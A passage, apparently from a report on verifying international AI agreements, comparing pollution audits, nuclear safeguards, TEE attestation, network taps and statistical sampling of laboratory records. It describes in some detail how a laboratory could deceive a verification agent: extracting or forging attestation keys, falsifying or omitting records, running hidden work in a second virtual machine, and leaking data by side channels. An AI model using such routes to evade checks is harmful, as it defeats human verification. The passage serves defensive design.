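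Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old rules chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many of these auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

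The researchers also checked the auditors' work. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (audit reading − repeat reading) / s,

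where s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these differences across the pollutants, so an auditor whose readings all matched would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the audit readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new rules reduced this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

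The false readings had a pattern. The table shows how many readings of particles in boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Repeat readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the particle limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. A figure just inside the limit was convenient because it showed compliance without looking implausibly good.

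A relying party could look for similar clustering in workload records, such as an unusual number of training runs just below the agreed threshold. But an honest laboratory might also plan its runs to stay just within the rules. Duflo and colleagues considered the same explanation for the factories, and could reject it only because they had the repeat readings.

In 2010, 15 audit companies worked under both sets of rules at once. The same companies reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay incentive had its own effect.

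### Whether honest reports changed behaviour

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The size of this effect is less certain than the fall in false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

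Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report could lead to a harsh penalty.

The regulator later adopted the approach. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator in 2012 approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecking by academic auditors, and implemented the changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the reform.

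A verification agent has no fee to lose, but people choose its model, write its prompt and check that it is connected to the right systems. If the laboratory hires those people, they have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Some auditors do report problems in the companies that pay them, as Trail of Bits and NCC Group did when they worked for Meta and published serious flaws in its service. But a treaty partner would be wise to have someone other than the laboratory choose and pay the reviewers.

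Random rechecks are a cheap way to catch frequent falsification. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one gets rechecked is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A laboratory with something to hide may need to falsify only one of a million records. Rechecking 20% of them would have a 20% chance of selecting the false one, and no chance of selecting a job that the laboratory had left out of the records. The regulator in Gujarat did not have this second problem, because it already knew where the factories were.

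### Seals and authenticated instruments in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors may be inspecting a state, and they have to leave equipment in its buildings for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

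The comparison is partly bookkeeping. For a store of plutonium, the expected stock is

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments.

A state could falsify its nuclear material accounts to make them balance, so inspectors also measure the material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) covers environmental sampling, containment and surveillance, and data security, as well as nuclear material accounting.

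Seals save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. An inspector closes a container with a wire and a seal, and on a later visit checks the wire and the container for damage. According to the IAEA, the inspector then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters for further examination. A newer seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate has unique patterns etched into its parts so that nobody can copy or replace it undetected. A seal does not stop anyone from opening a container. It also can't show that the contents were correct when the inspector closed it, so someone has to check them first.

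Cameras and other instruments have to work without an inspector present. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), from the European association for safeguards research, gives the example of a device running unattended for three months. The paper says the data must be authentic, meaning that inspectors can recognise falsified data, and concludes that the device must be able to indicate tampering. A digital signature on each picture would not be enough by itself, because someone who opened the camera might get the signing key, much as researchers obtained attestation keys from servers.

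Even an untouched camera with an uncompromised key can record a false scene. The inspected party might move the material out of view or place something in front of the lens. The picture would still be an authentic output of the camera, just as an attestation quote can be genuine when the records are false. This is one reason to compare camera footage with seals, accounts and physical samples, which may contradict the false scene.

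Inspectors and plant operators share some instruments, which saves money but gives the operator a reason to handle them. According to an IAEA presentation, the agency must approve and install every upgrade and software patch. The operator may have to wait for the data, and might never receive some of it. An AI laboratory could expect similar restrictions if its own monitoring equipment also supplied data to the verification agent, and it would no longer be free to update the software whenever it liked.

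### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It presented some plutonium, which it said came from a single reprocessing campaign. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and leaves radioactive waste.

The inspectors could test this claim because plutonium has several isotopes, and their proportions change as the fuel spends longer in the reactor. Let r be the ratio of a heavier isotope to a lighter one, corrected for radioactive decay. If the plutonium and the waste both came from one batch of fuel with the declared history, then

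r(plutonium) = r(waste) = r(declared history).

The IAEA reported that North Korea's plutonium, its waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with one another and with a single reprocessing campaign. According to the agency, the waste indicated that there should be some plutonium that North Korea had not declared, but it could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

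The samples came from North Korea's own site, so the state had some control over what inspectors saw. But to make the waste match its declaration, it would have had to prepare physical material with the right composition and anticipate which samples the inspectors would take and how they would analyse them. The inspectors had an advantage because they could check the declaration, which was easy to falsify, against waste that was hard to falsify. Records that an AI laboratory keeps on its own computers are much easier to alter than such waste.

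Inspectors found the contradiction but could not determine how much plutonium was missing. From 1993, North Korea denied the IAEA access to the information and places it needed. About a decade later, the country disabled the seals and surveillance at its facilities, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* recorded that the agency still could not verify whether the 1992 declaration was correct and complete. Inspectors could detect a false declaration through sampling, but they needed further access to find out what had happened, and a treaty has to provide for that access in advance.

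If the IAEA has not finished evaluating whether a state has undeclared material or activities, it draws a conclusion only about the material the state declared. A verification agent could likewise limit its verdict to the submitted records.

### Fraud that nobody discovered

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear arms control. These systems detected every serious violation that later became known, but there were only a few, which limits how much this record shows about their reliability. Earlier systems concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

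Undetected violations do not appear in these records. If ten states cheated, inspectors caught three, and the other seven never came to light, the published record would show three attempts and three detections. Similarly, according to the IAEA presentation, "I don't know" is the agency's only valid answer to whether anyone has tried to tamper with its instruments and data if it has not properly authenticated them.

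A second measurement revealed the problem at Volkswagen and in North Korea, but a fraud that fooled both measurements would not be among the known cases. The two cases therefore show that an independent measurement can expose a false record, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it will.

The Gujarat study provides better evidence of how often inspection data is falsified because the researchers rechecked plants without waiting for a scandal, which let them estimate that 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The figure applies to one audit market that regulators, auditors and factories already considered unreliable, so it is weak evidence of how often AI laboratories would cheat. An AI inspection system would need its own checks on laboratories that nobody suspects, starting before the first known violation.

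## Protecting attestation keys and hardware

IAEA inspectors bring their own seals, so they don't have to trust the inspected state to supply genuine ones. A relying party that checks an attestation quote is in a weaker position, because it has to trust the chip company that supplied the signing key.

### Who can certify a key

Let R be the maker's public root key and ρ the matching secret. For each chip, the maker signs the public half Q of the attestation key, which gives a certificate C = Sign(ρ, Q). Leaving out the intermediate certificates, a relying party accepts a quote with contents m and signature σ if

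Verify(R, Q, C) and Verify(Q, m, σ) both succeed.

Neither check requires a chip to exist. Someone who holds ρ can create a key pair on a laptop, certify the public key and sign any measurement with the private key. Someone who kept a copy of a real chip's secret can do the same without ρ. Gloria Z calls key provenance, the question of where keys come from, the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

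Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In an ordinary cloud service, these three parties might be Microsoft, Intel and a bank, which have little reason to conspire. If China inspected an American laboratory that used Intel processors, the laboratory would both run the chip and supply the data, and the US government would have legal power over Intel.

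One remedy is to require a second certificate for each attestation key. An international inspectorate could issue it after examining the machine, and the relying party could reject any quote without it. The maker could then no longer invent a key for a chip that did not exist, although it could still use a copy it had kept of a real chip's secret.

The maker also signs the firmware, and malicious firmware could report a false measurement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggest revoking the maker's authority to approve system software and giving it to the relying party. The laboratory would probably object, since its rival could then approve firmware that leaked its secrets. Requiring both sides to sign each update would be easier to accept.

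### Revoking keys and refusing old firmware

When a maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key to a public revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its lists to limit the damage. But the sample checking tool supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fakes. A relying party should fetch the latest list for every inspection.

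Revocation works only after somebody notices the theft, and a cheating laboratory would not announce it as academic researchers do. If the laboratory stole a key in January and an investigator found out in October, about 40 weekly verdicts could be false. The relying party should therefore keep every quote so it can identify the doubtful verdicts and demand new inspections. Revocation also does not protect against the maker, which controls the list, or against an attack like DDRop, which steals no key.

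Refusing outdated firmware blocks forgeries, such as Fabricked, that rely on flaws the maker has already fixed. This takes constant attention. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware, or about one a week. Updates can't fix flaws in a chip's earliest start-up code if the maker has burned that code into permanent memory, as makers often do. TEE.fail showed that a forger can also use a key from a fully updated machine.

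A strict firmware rule makes the relying party more dependent on the maker, because the relying party has in effect agreed to accept whatever the maker signs next. The parties could take two weeks to review each update before it became compulsory, but the flaw it fixes would remain exploitable until then.

### Tying a key to a known machine

Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a quote looks the same whether the server is in a large commercial data centre or a garage. A list of approved machines would make a key extracted from a second-hand server useless.

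Intel processors already have a suitable serial number, the Platform Provisioning ID. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that it is unique to each processor and can link a quote to a known machine. According to Flashbots, Google publishes a registry where anyone can check whether the number in a TDX quote belongs to one of its servers. An inspectorate could keep a similar list, such as the twelve servers on which a laboratory may run its verification agent. Cloud companies sometimes move a running virtual machine to another server, which changes the number, so the rules would have to forbid such moves or require a new quote after each one.

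The number shows which machine the key came from, not where the signing took place. If the laboratory extracted the key from one of its twelve approved servers, the forged quote would contain an approved number.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger link, in which the quote would have to agree with evidence from a root of trust belonging to the data centre's owner, such as a Trusted Platform Module (a separate security chip in the server). A forger would then have to defeat two devices from different makers. Intel has announced Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* says specifically addresses physical attacks.

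*Proof of Cloud* assumes that the data centre is a disinterested third party that would damage its reputation by attacking its own servers. This is reasonable when Google rents a server to a blockchain company, but not when a laboratory owns the data centre and wants a false verdict. The second device used in an inspection should therefore belong to the relying party.

Someone also has to check each machine before it goes on the list. zkVerify (2025), a company that checks cryptographic proofs, describes a session in which participants used prepared scripts, random challenges and live checks of TDX quotes to enrol machines in a shared registry. Such a process is practical for twelve servers but not for 100,000, and it would miss a key that someone had extracted beforehand. To rule that out, inspectors would have to track the processors from the factory or have each chip create a new key after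 they had secured the room.

Commercial interest in such checks has been uneven. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that after a talk in November 2024, a working group that included people from Google formed to improve Intel's attestation procedure, but that the effort faded when several members moved on. The cheap memory attacks appeared in 2025.

### Guards and seals

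Guarding the approved servers makes it harder to extract their keys or install an interposer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose overlapping cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could detect tampering without revealing what the chips were computing. Inspectors would be present for much of the initial installation and would return at random, when equipment changed, or when the relying party demanded a visit.

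The parties should keep the number of machines that can sign a verdict as small as possible, because one stolen key is enough to forge one. Having fewer machines also makes tampering easier to find. If the laboratory has modified one of 1,000 servers and inspectors open 50, they have a 5% chance of choosing the modified one. With twelve servers, they can open them all.

Inspectors can seal a server cheaply with glitter set in adhesive, photographing its random pattern and comparing it later. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts seals only as an additional layer. He doubts that anyone can soon guarantee that they will withstand a highly capable state, and wants cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds to watch the equipment throughout. Neither seals nor monitoring would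 stop the software attacks or a maker that signs false quotes in another country.

### Changes to the chip

SC Media reports that the memory attacks worked on both Intel and AMD because both use the same deterministic encryption mode, AES-XTS. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, probabilistic encryption, which produces different ciphertext each time the same data is encrypted, would resist them.

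One way to do this is to count the writes. Let v be the number of times the processor has written to address a. It could store

c = E(K, a, v, p) and t = MAC(K′, a, v, c),

where p is the data, K and K′ are secret keys, and the MAC is a short check value that nobody can calculate without K′. Because v changes with every write, an observer can no longer recognise a repeated value. If an attacker alters c, then t no longer matches.

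An attacker could still put back an old c together with its old v and t, much as DDRop makes old data reappear. The processor therefore needs a reliable record of the latest v for every address. It can hash these counters in groups, hash the resulting hashes in groups, and repeat until a single value remains, which it keeps inside the chip. An old counter would then produce a final value that doesn't match the stored one.

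This protection takes a lot of extra memory and can slow reads. If each 64-byte block of memory needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value, that adds 25%, so a terabyte of protected memory needs another 256 gigabytes, not counting the hashes. If each hash covers eight entries, the tree has twelve levels, and checking a single read may require several more.

Such a chip would defeat the known ways of reading, altering or replaying its memory. An observer would still see which addresses it used, and the design would not prevent firmware flaws or misuse of the maker's keys. It would also require new chips. Software on existing chips can hide some repeated values, and TEE.fail recommends this, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that it is likely to be expensive.

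Baker, Kulp and colleagues calculate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That figure applies to schemes in which every AI chip must attest to its own work. An agent that runs on a few dedicated servers would need far fewer new chips, though someone would still have to design and manufacture them.

A different change concerns the key itself. When some memory cells receive power, tiny manufacturing differences make each one settle at 0 or 1 in a pattern particular to that chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses irregularities of this kind to produce a key. If r is the pattern and w is stored data that corrects small reading errors, the chip calculates

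d = KDF(Correct(r, w)),

where KDF is a function that turns the corrected pattern into a key. The maker has no list of secrets to copy or surrender, because nobody chose them, and a thief who opens a switched-off chip finds no stored key.

Gloria Z sees physical unclonable functions (PUFs) as a possible way to avoid trusting the maker with keys. However, the maker could still design a chip that revealed its private key during factory testing. The chip also has to use the private key to sign, and the TEE.fail attack recovered a key by observing signing operations. If the maker certifies the public key, it can still certify one that belongs to no chip, so inspectors would have to record each public key from the chip themselves.

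### Three processors that must agree

A relying party could also avoid depending on any single processor maker, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested for their audits. For example, the laboratory's million records could go to three copies of the agent, running on processors from Intel, AMD and Huawei, and the relying party would accept "no" only if all three copies signed it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list these companies among the designers that have introduced or announced confidential computing.

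Assume that the laboratory has a 10% chance of secretly compromising each processor. If its attempts are independent, its chance of compromising all three is

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The rule also creates false alarms. If each processor has a 2% chance of failing for an innocent reason, an honest laboratory has a 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% chance of getting no verdict. Accepting any two matching answers would reduce this to about 0.1%, but would raise a laboratory's chance of cheating successfully to 2.8%.

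Now add a chance s that some single event compromises all three processors at once. The laboratory's chance of success becomes

s + (1 − s) × 0.1³.

| Chance of a shared compromise | Forgery succeeds with one processor | Forgery succeeds with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.1% |

Three processors reduce the risk a hundredfold if there is no chance of a shared compromise, but less than threefold if that chance is 5%.

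If three servers running copies of the agent share a building, they can be compromised together, because a guard who lets a technician reach one can let him reach all three. If every copy uses the same model, one misleading record can also fool all of them without any attack on the hardware.

The processors may also have the same flaw, as Intel's and AMD's did in the TEE.fail attack. TEE.fail broke NVIDIA's attestation too, according to SecurityWeek, so adding an NVIDIA chip as a third check would not have helped.

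Other flaws have affected one maker at a time. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists CacheWarp against AMD's SEV-SNP, TDXdown against Intel's TDX, and AMD's faulty check on microcode signatures. A second maker's processor would probably have exposed a forgery based on any of these. The record is too small and too dependent on what researchers chose to study to estimate s reliably.

However strongly the compromises are linked, the laboratory must still defeat every processor, so

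P(all three) ≤ the smallest of the three separate probabilities.

China therefore wouldn't need to trust Intel or AMD if it had good reason to trust the third processor, and an American relying party could likewise rely on one of the others.

### Open chips or separate chips

Gloria Z and Cankaya draw different conclusions from these weaknesses. Gloria Z wrote her analysis during a MIRI fellowship, and neither she nor Cankaya claims to speak for MIRI.

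Gloria Z would build on the confidential services that companies already sell. Customers want proof that nobody can read their data, so AI companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems that a treaty would face. Inspectors could then add their own requirements to equipment already in use, instead of persuading companies to install something unprofitable.

Gloria Z thinks the largest remaining problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are developing security chips with open designs, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She compares these designs with Linux and the standard cryptographic algorithms, which rivals share because anyone can examine them. She accepts that today's TEEs are too vulnerable for a treaty, but thinks years of testing can reduce the problems that the many known attacks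 exposed.

A published design does not show what a factory put in the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, physically present but not in control of the rest of the processor. To check, inspectors could remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, and Harack, Trager and colleagues know of no way to prove that another chip is identical to it.

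Choosing chips at random for destructive inspection would help. If a laboratory supplied 100 chips for its verification servers and inspectors destroyed 90 at random to examine them, a single altered chip would have only a 10% chance of ending up in use. This assumes that the microscope would reveal the alteration. Cankaya cites a hidden circuit change that was nearly impossible to see because it altered the chemical treatment of the silicon and added no components. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research suggesting that close examination of selected areas could detect even such subtle changes.

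Cankaya proposes doing without chips that both sides trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for thirty years to build shared electronics for inspections, and he says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side trusts only a small computer that it made itself. The laboratory, the relying party and a third party would each have a cluster in the laboratory's building, cut off from outside networks. All three would receive the same records, and no verdict would be released until their answers matched.

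The only components that both sides must inspect contain no digital logic, such as fibre splitters, which join strands of glass so that one signal goes to two places. One splitter lets the laboratory see everything the relying party's computer sends out. The laboratory then converts the outgoing light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the signal. Another splitter lets the relying party check that the laboratory has not changed the answer.

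A simple home-made computer cannot run a large AI model, so Cankaya has it supervise a powerful but untrusted commercial chip. To check a claimed result y, the home-made computer sends the chip the inputs x and compares the chip's answer with y. It withholds y so that a compromised chip cannot just return the expected answer.

This works well for repeating a calculation that the laboratory says it did. It helps less when an agent has to decide whether ten experiments were really one training run, because there is no earlier answer to compare against. The parties would have to rely on agreement between the three clusters. If all three used the same model on the same type of commercial chip, they would again share a weakness, but if they used different models, disagreements not caused by tampering would become more common.

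Cankaya wants the whole system, including network taps to record the laboratory's traffic, to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. He also wants deployment to take weeks or months, using mostly existing parts. These are design targets from a working draft, on which he invites corrections. Engineers have not yet tested the combined system against attackers, and Cankaya has not settled how to install the clusters and supply their power securely.

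Open security chips would take longer if they had to be built into AI processors, which take years to develop. Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort, using simple monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected.

Gloria Z's approach looks more practical for a regulator supervising companies in its own country, since the regulator can often trust the chip maker and the products already exist. Cankaya's approach has a clear advantage against forgery between rival states, because the inspected government cannot order a domestic chip company to sign for the other side's computer. But the laboratory would have to let a computer built by the rival state read its model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

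## Tying verification data to its source

A laboratory that cannot forge an attestation quote can still give a genuine agent false records. Suppose it carries out a prohibited training run in March and the agent inspects its records in June. The laboratory could record the run truthfully and then edit the entry in May, record it as something harmless from the start, or leave it out altogether.

An edited entry is the easiest to expose because it will no longer match a hash handed over before the edit. To expose an entry that was false when it was written, the relying party needs either evidence from a source the laboratory does not control, such as a device on the network cable, or a way to repeat the work. A missing entry leaves nothing to compare, so the relying party has to estimate how much work the chips could have done and check whether the records account for all of it.

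### Fixing a record in advance

A commitment is a hash that fixes a record without revealing it. When a job ends, the laboratory calculates

h = H(r ‖ x),

where x is the record and r is a random number, and sends h to the relying party. At the inspection, the laboratory supplies x and r, and the agent checks that they still give h. The random number is there because workload records are short and predictable. Without it, the relying party could hash every plausible entry until one matched, and so read the record.

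The timing of the hashes matters as much as the hashes themselves. Rowstron's agent also starts from a list of hashes, but the laboratory produces that list at the start of the audit, after it has had months to edit its files. If the laboratory instead commits to its records every evening, it has to decide that day whether to falsify one, before it knows which records anyone will ask to see.

The laboratory can combine a day's commitments into a single value with a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To show that a particular record was among a million, the laboratory supplies the record and about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Gloria Z describes an audit that works this way, in which the relying party picks network packets at random and the operator has to show that each one was part of an earlier commitment.

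However, commitments that the laboratory calculates from its own log only stop it from changing its story later.

### From the network cable to the finding

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya takes the hashes from the network cable instead of the laboratory's log. He assumes that a group of AI chips, called a pod, can communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable. He follows one request to an AI model through the system.

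The question enters the pod and the answer leaves it over the same cable, mixed with file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' traffic. A network tap copies all of this traffic, hashes it in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. The tap has no software for an attacker to reprogram, and it does not identify where one file ends and the next begins. It also does not send timestamps, because a compromised tap could hide stolen data in their last digits. Instead, the laboratory and the relying party each record when the hashes arrive.

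Both sides receive the same hashes over a split optical fibre. The laboratory recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent only those hashes. It keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that matches stretches of hashes to jobs. The manifest is only the laboratory's claim about what the traffic contained.

Later, the relying party chooses hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to isolated computers that the two sides and a third party keep in the laboratory's building. The laboratory must then enter the original traffic behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the details needed to repeat the work.

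The computers check the traffic against the hashes, rebuild the files and run the model again on the same question. If the new answer matches the one that crossed the cable, another program checks whether the job was allowed. A verification agent could do this step, since it may take judgement. The computers release a finding only if they agree. When nothing is wrong, the finding can be just the list of hashes they checked. If a job broke the rules, the finding can identify the suspicious hashes.

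A laboratory that cannot produce traffic matching a chosen hash fails the challenge outright. Without this rule, it could hide false records by claiming to have lost them. Cankaya treats a failed recalculation more cautiously, because the laboratory may have described the job wrongly or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Disagreement between the computers blocks the finding and calls for an investigation under rules that the parties have to set in the agreement. They also need to limit how often such faults may occur, because a computer could disagree on purpose and use each fault to send its owner one bit of information.

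Because the laboratory keeps the traffic, the relying party can recheck old jobs with better software. A later agent might detect a false record that an earlier one accepted, and a laboratory planning to cheat would have to account for that risk.

### Repeating the calculation

Recomputation exposes many entries that were false from the start. When the manifest lists an approved model m, an input u and an output y, the isolated computers calculate m(u) and compare it with y. If the laboratory had used a forbidden model instead, the approved one would be very unlikely to produce the same output word for word.

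Repeating a calculation honestly can also give a different result, because computers round numbers. On an AI chip, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. A model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. A tiny difference can eventually change a word in the model's answer.

Cankaya argues that the laboratory can avoid this by recording the type of chip, the exact model weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the laboratory has to record just one whole number per step. He has written software that imitates the rounding of AI chips and used it to reproduce the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. A looser test that accepted any answer statistically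 close to the recorded one could let a laboratory hide information in the permitted differences.

A matching result shows that the described calculation gives the recorded output, but not that the laboratory described the job's purpose honestly, so parts of one training run could still pass as separate experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists as an open problem how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

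The design is further along for models that answer questions than for training. When a model is answering questions, the tapped boundary can surround a pod of a few hundred chips. A training run may spread over thousands of chips that exchange huge amounts of data with one another, so the relying party would have to draw the boundary around all of them or tap internal links that carry far more traffic than the outside cable.

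### How many records to check

Recomputing a million jobs would take about as much computing as the jobs themselves, so the relying party checks a random sample. Let f be the share of records that are false and n the number of independent checks. Each check picks an honest record with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the laboratory has falsified 10,000 of its million records, the falsified fraction f is 1%, and 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only 100, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance, and the relying party needs about 30,000 checks to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/f checks.

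| Records checked | Chance of finding a false record if 10,000 are false | Chance of finding a false record if 100 are false | Chance of a false alarm if none are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 26% | 95% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that 0.1% of honest records fail the check by accident.

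The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total. Three hundred checks would work as well for a billion records if 1% of them were false. Cankaya uses this to argue that even slow zero-knowledge proofs could be useful. He takes a published system that needs 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A company with 200,000 processors might answer 17 billion requests a day, and 100 of those processors could check about 11,000 of the requests. If every check passed, there would be 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. The isolated computers would then be unnecessary. But these proofs use whole numbers and do not reproduce a chip's rounding, so their results would not exactly match the recorded ones. Nobody has yet combined such a proof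 with an exact imitation of the rounding.

Sampling is much weaker when the violation is a single entry among a million, since 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. More detailed records improve the odds. If each record covered the same amount of computing, a run that used 1% of the computing would fill 1% of the records, whatever the laboratory called the run.

The formula assumes that the laboratory cannot predict which jobs the relying party will choose. The relying party must therefore choose after it has received the commitments, using random numbers that the laboratory cannot influence. If the relying party always asked for the largest jobs, the laboratory would falsify the small ones.

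It also assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If a check does so only with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ.

If f is 1% and d is 50%, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a falsification, instead of 95%. A laboratory that had practised on a copy of the system might know a kind of falsification that always passed. Then d would be zero, and even 30,000 checks would find nothing.

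Checks that are too sensitive cause false alarms. If 0.1% of honest records fail by accident, an honest laboratory has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. If the relying party used 30,000 checks to look for 100 false records, it should expect about 30 false alarms and only three real discoveries, and it would have to tell them apart. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require an accidental failure rate below about one in 6,000 for 300 checks, and one in 600,000 for 30,000.

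Repeating a failed check would remove some false alarms, because a temporary hardware fault should disappear the second time. A false record should fail again, but an honest record that the software handles wrongly would too. The parties therefore need to test the system on a large amount of honest work before they rely on it.

No amount of sampling can find a record that the laboratory never committed, because the relying party draws its sample from the commitments.

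### A second virtual machine

The laboratory controls the hypervisor, the program that starts virtual machines, so it can leave a job out of the logs without tampering with any attested software. It can train a model in a second virtual machine while the first accurately logs only its own work. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan".

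A tap on the pod's cable would narrow the gap, because it hashes the traffic of both machines. The laboratory would have to explain every byte that left the pod through the cable, including those the second machine sent. The laboratory could avoid the tap by keeping the hidden work inside the pod, or by sending data another way, such as through radio signals or the power lines.

Cankaya thinks defenders can keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second much more easily than they can stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each would take about 25 years to copy out. The same rate would allow 125 characters of text a second, so the limit does more to stop the laboratory from removing a hidden model than from using one.

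### How little hidden work is enough

Gloria Z's rough estimate of how soon 1% of a data centre could break the proposed treaty shows how precise the relying party has to be. With 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that 1% is

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Reaching the threshold of 10²⁴ operations would then take

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days,

which she rounds to 100. This assumes that the hidden chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

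As data centres grow, a smaller hidden share of their chips is enough to matter. A run that needs 100 chips uses only 0.1% of the chips in a data centre with 100,000.

Compute accounting is the attempt to show that too little capacity is left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry in which the operator lists what its chips did. Inspectors count the chips and the relying party verifies a share of the listed work, partly by re-running it. If N chips are available for t hours and the relying party has verified V chip-hours, the unexplained remainder is

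U = N·t − V.

The laboratory passes if U is smaller than a violation would require. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁴ operations take about 278,000 chip-hours. Over 116 days, 10,000 chips provide 27.8 million chip-hours, so the relying party has to account for more than 99% of those hours.

Three hundred random checks would not be enough to rule out the hidden run. Even if every record covers an equal amount of computing and every check succeeds, 300 clean checks show with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of the recorded work is false, and 1% is enough for the hidden run. With 3,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.1%, and at that share the run would take more than three years.

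A laboratory could also hide work by overstating how long its declared jobs took. If a job took 90 hours and the laboratory reports 100, it can use the other ten for hidden work without leaving a gap in its records. Recomputation can reveal the overstatement if it shows how long the job should have taken. But real jobs don't keep every part of a chip busy, because chips often wait for data. If declared jobs used 40% of the chips' theoretical capacity, the relying party would need to know whether the other 60% was actually idle. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimating the best speed a given job could reach on given equipment is an open problem.

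### Power, network and memory checks

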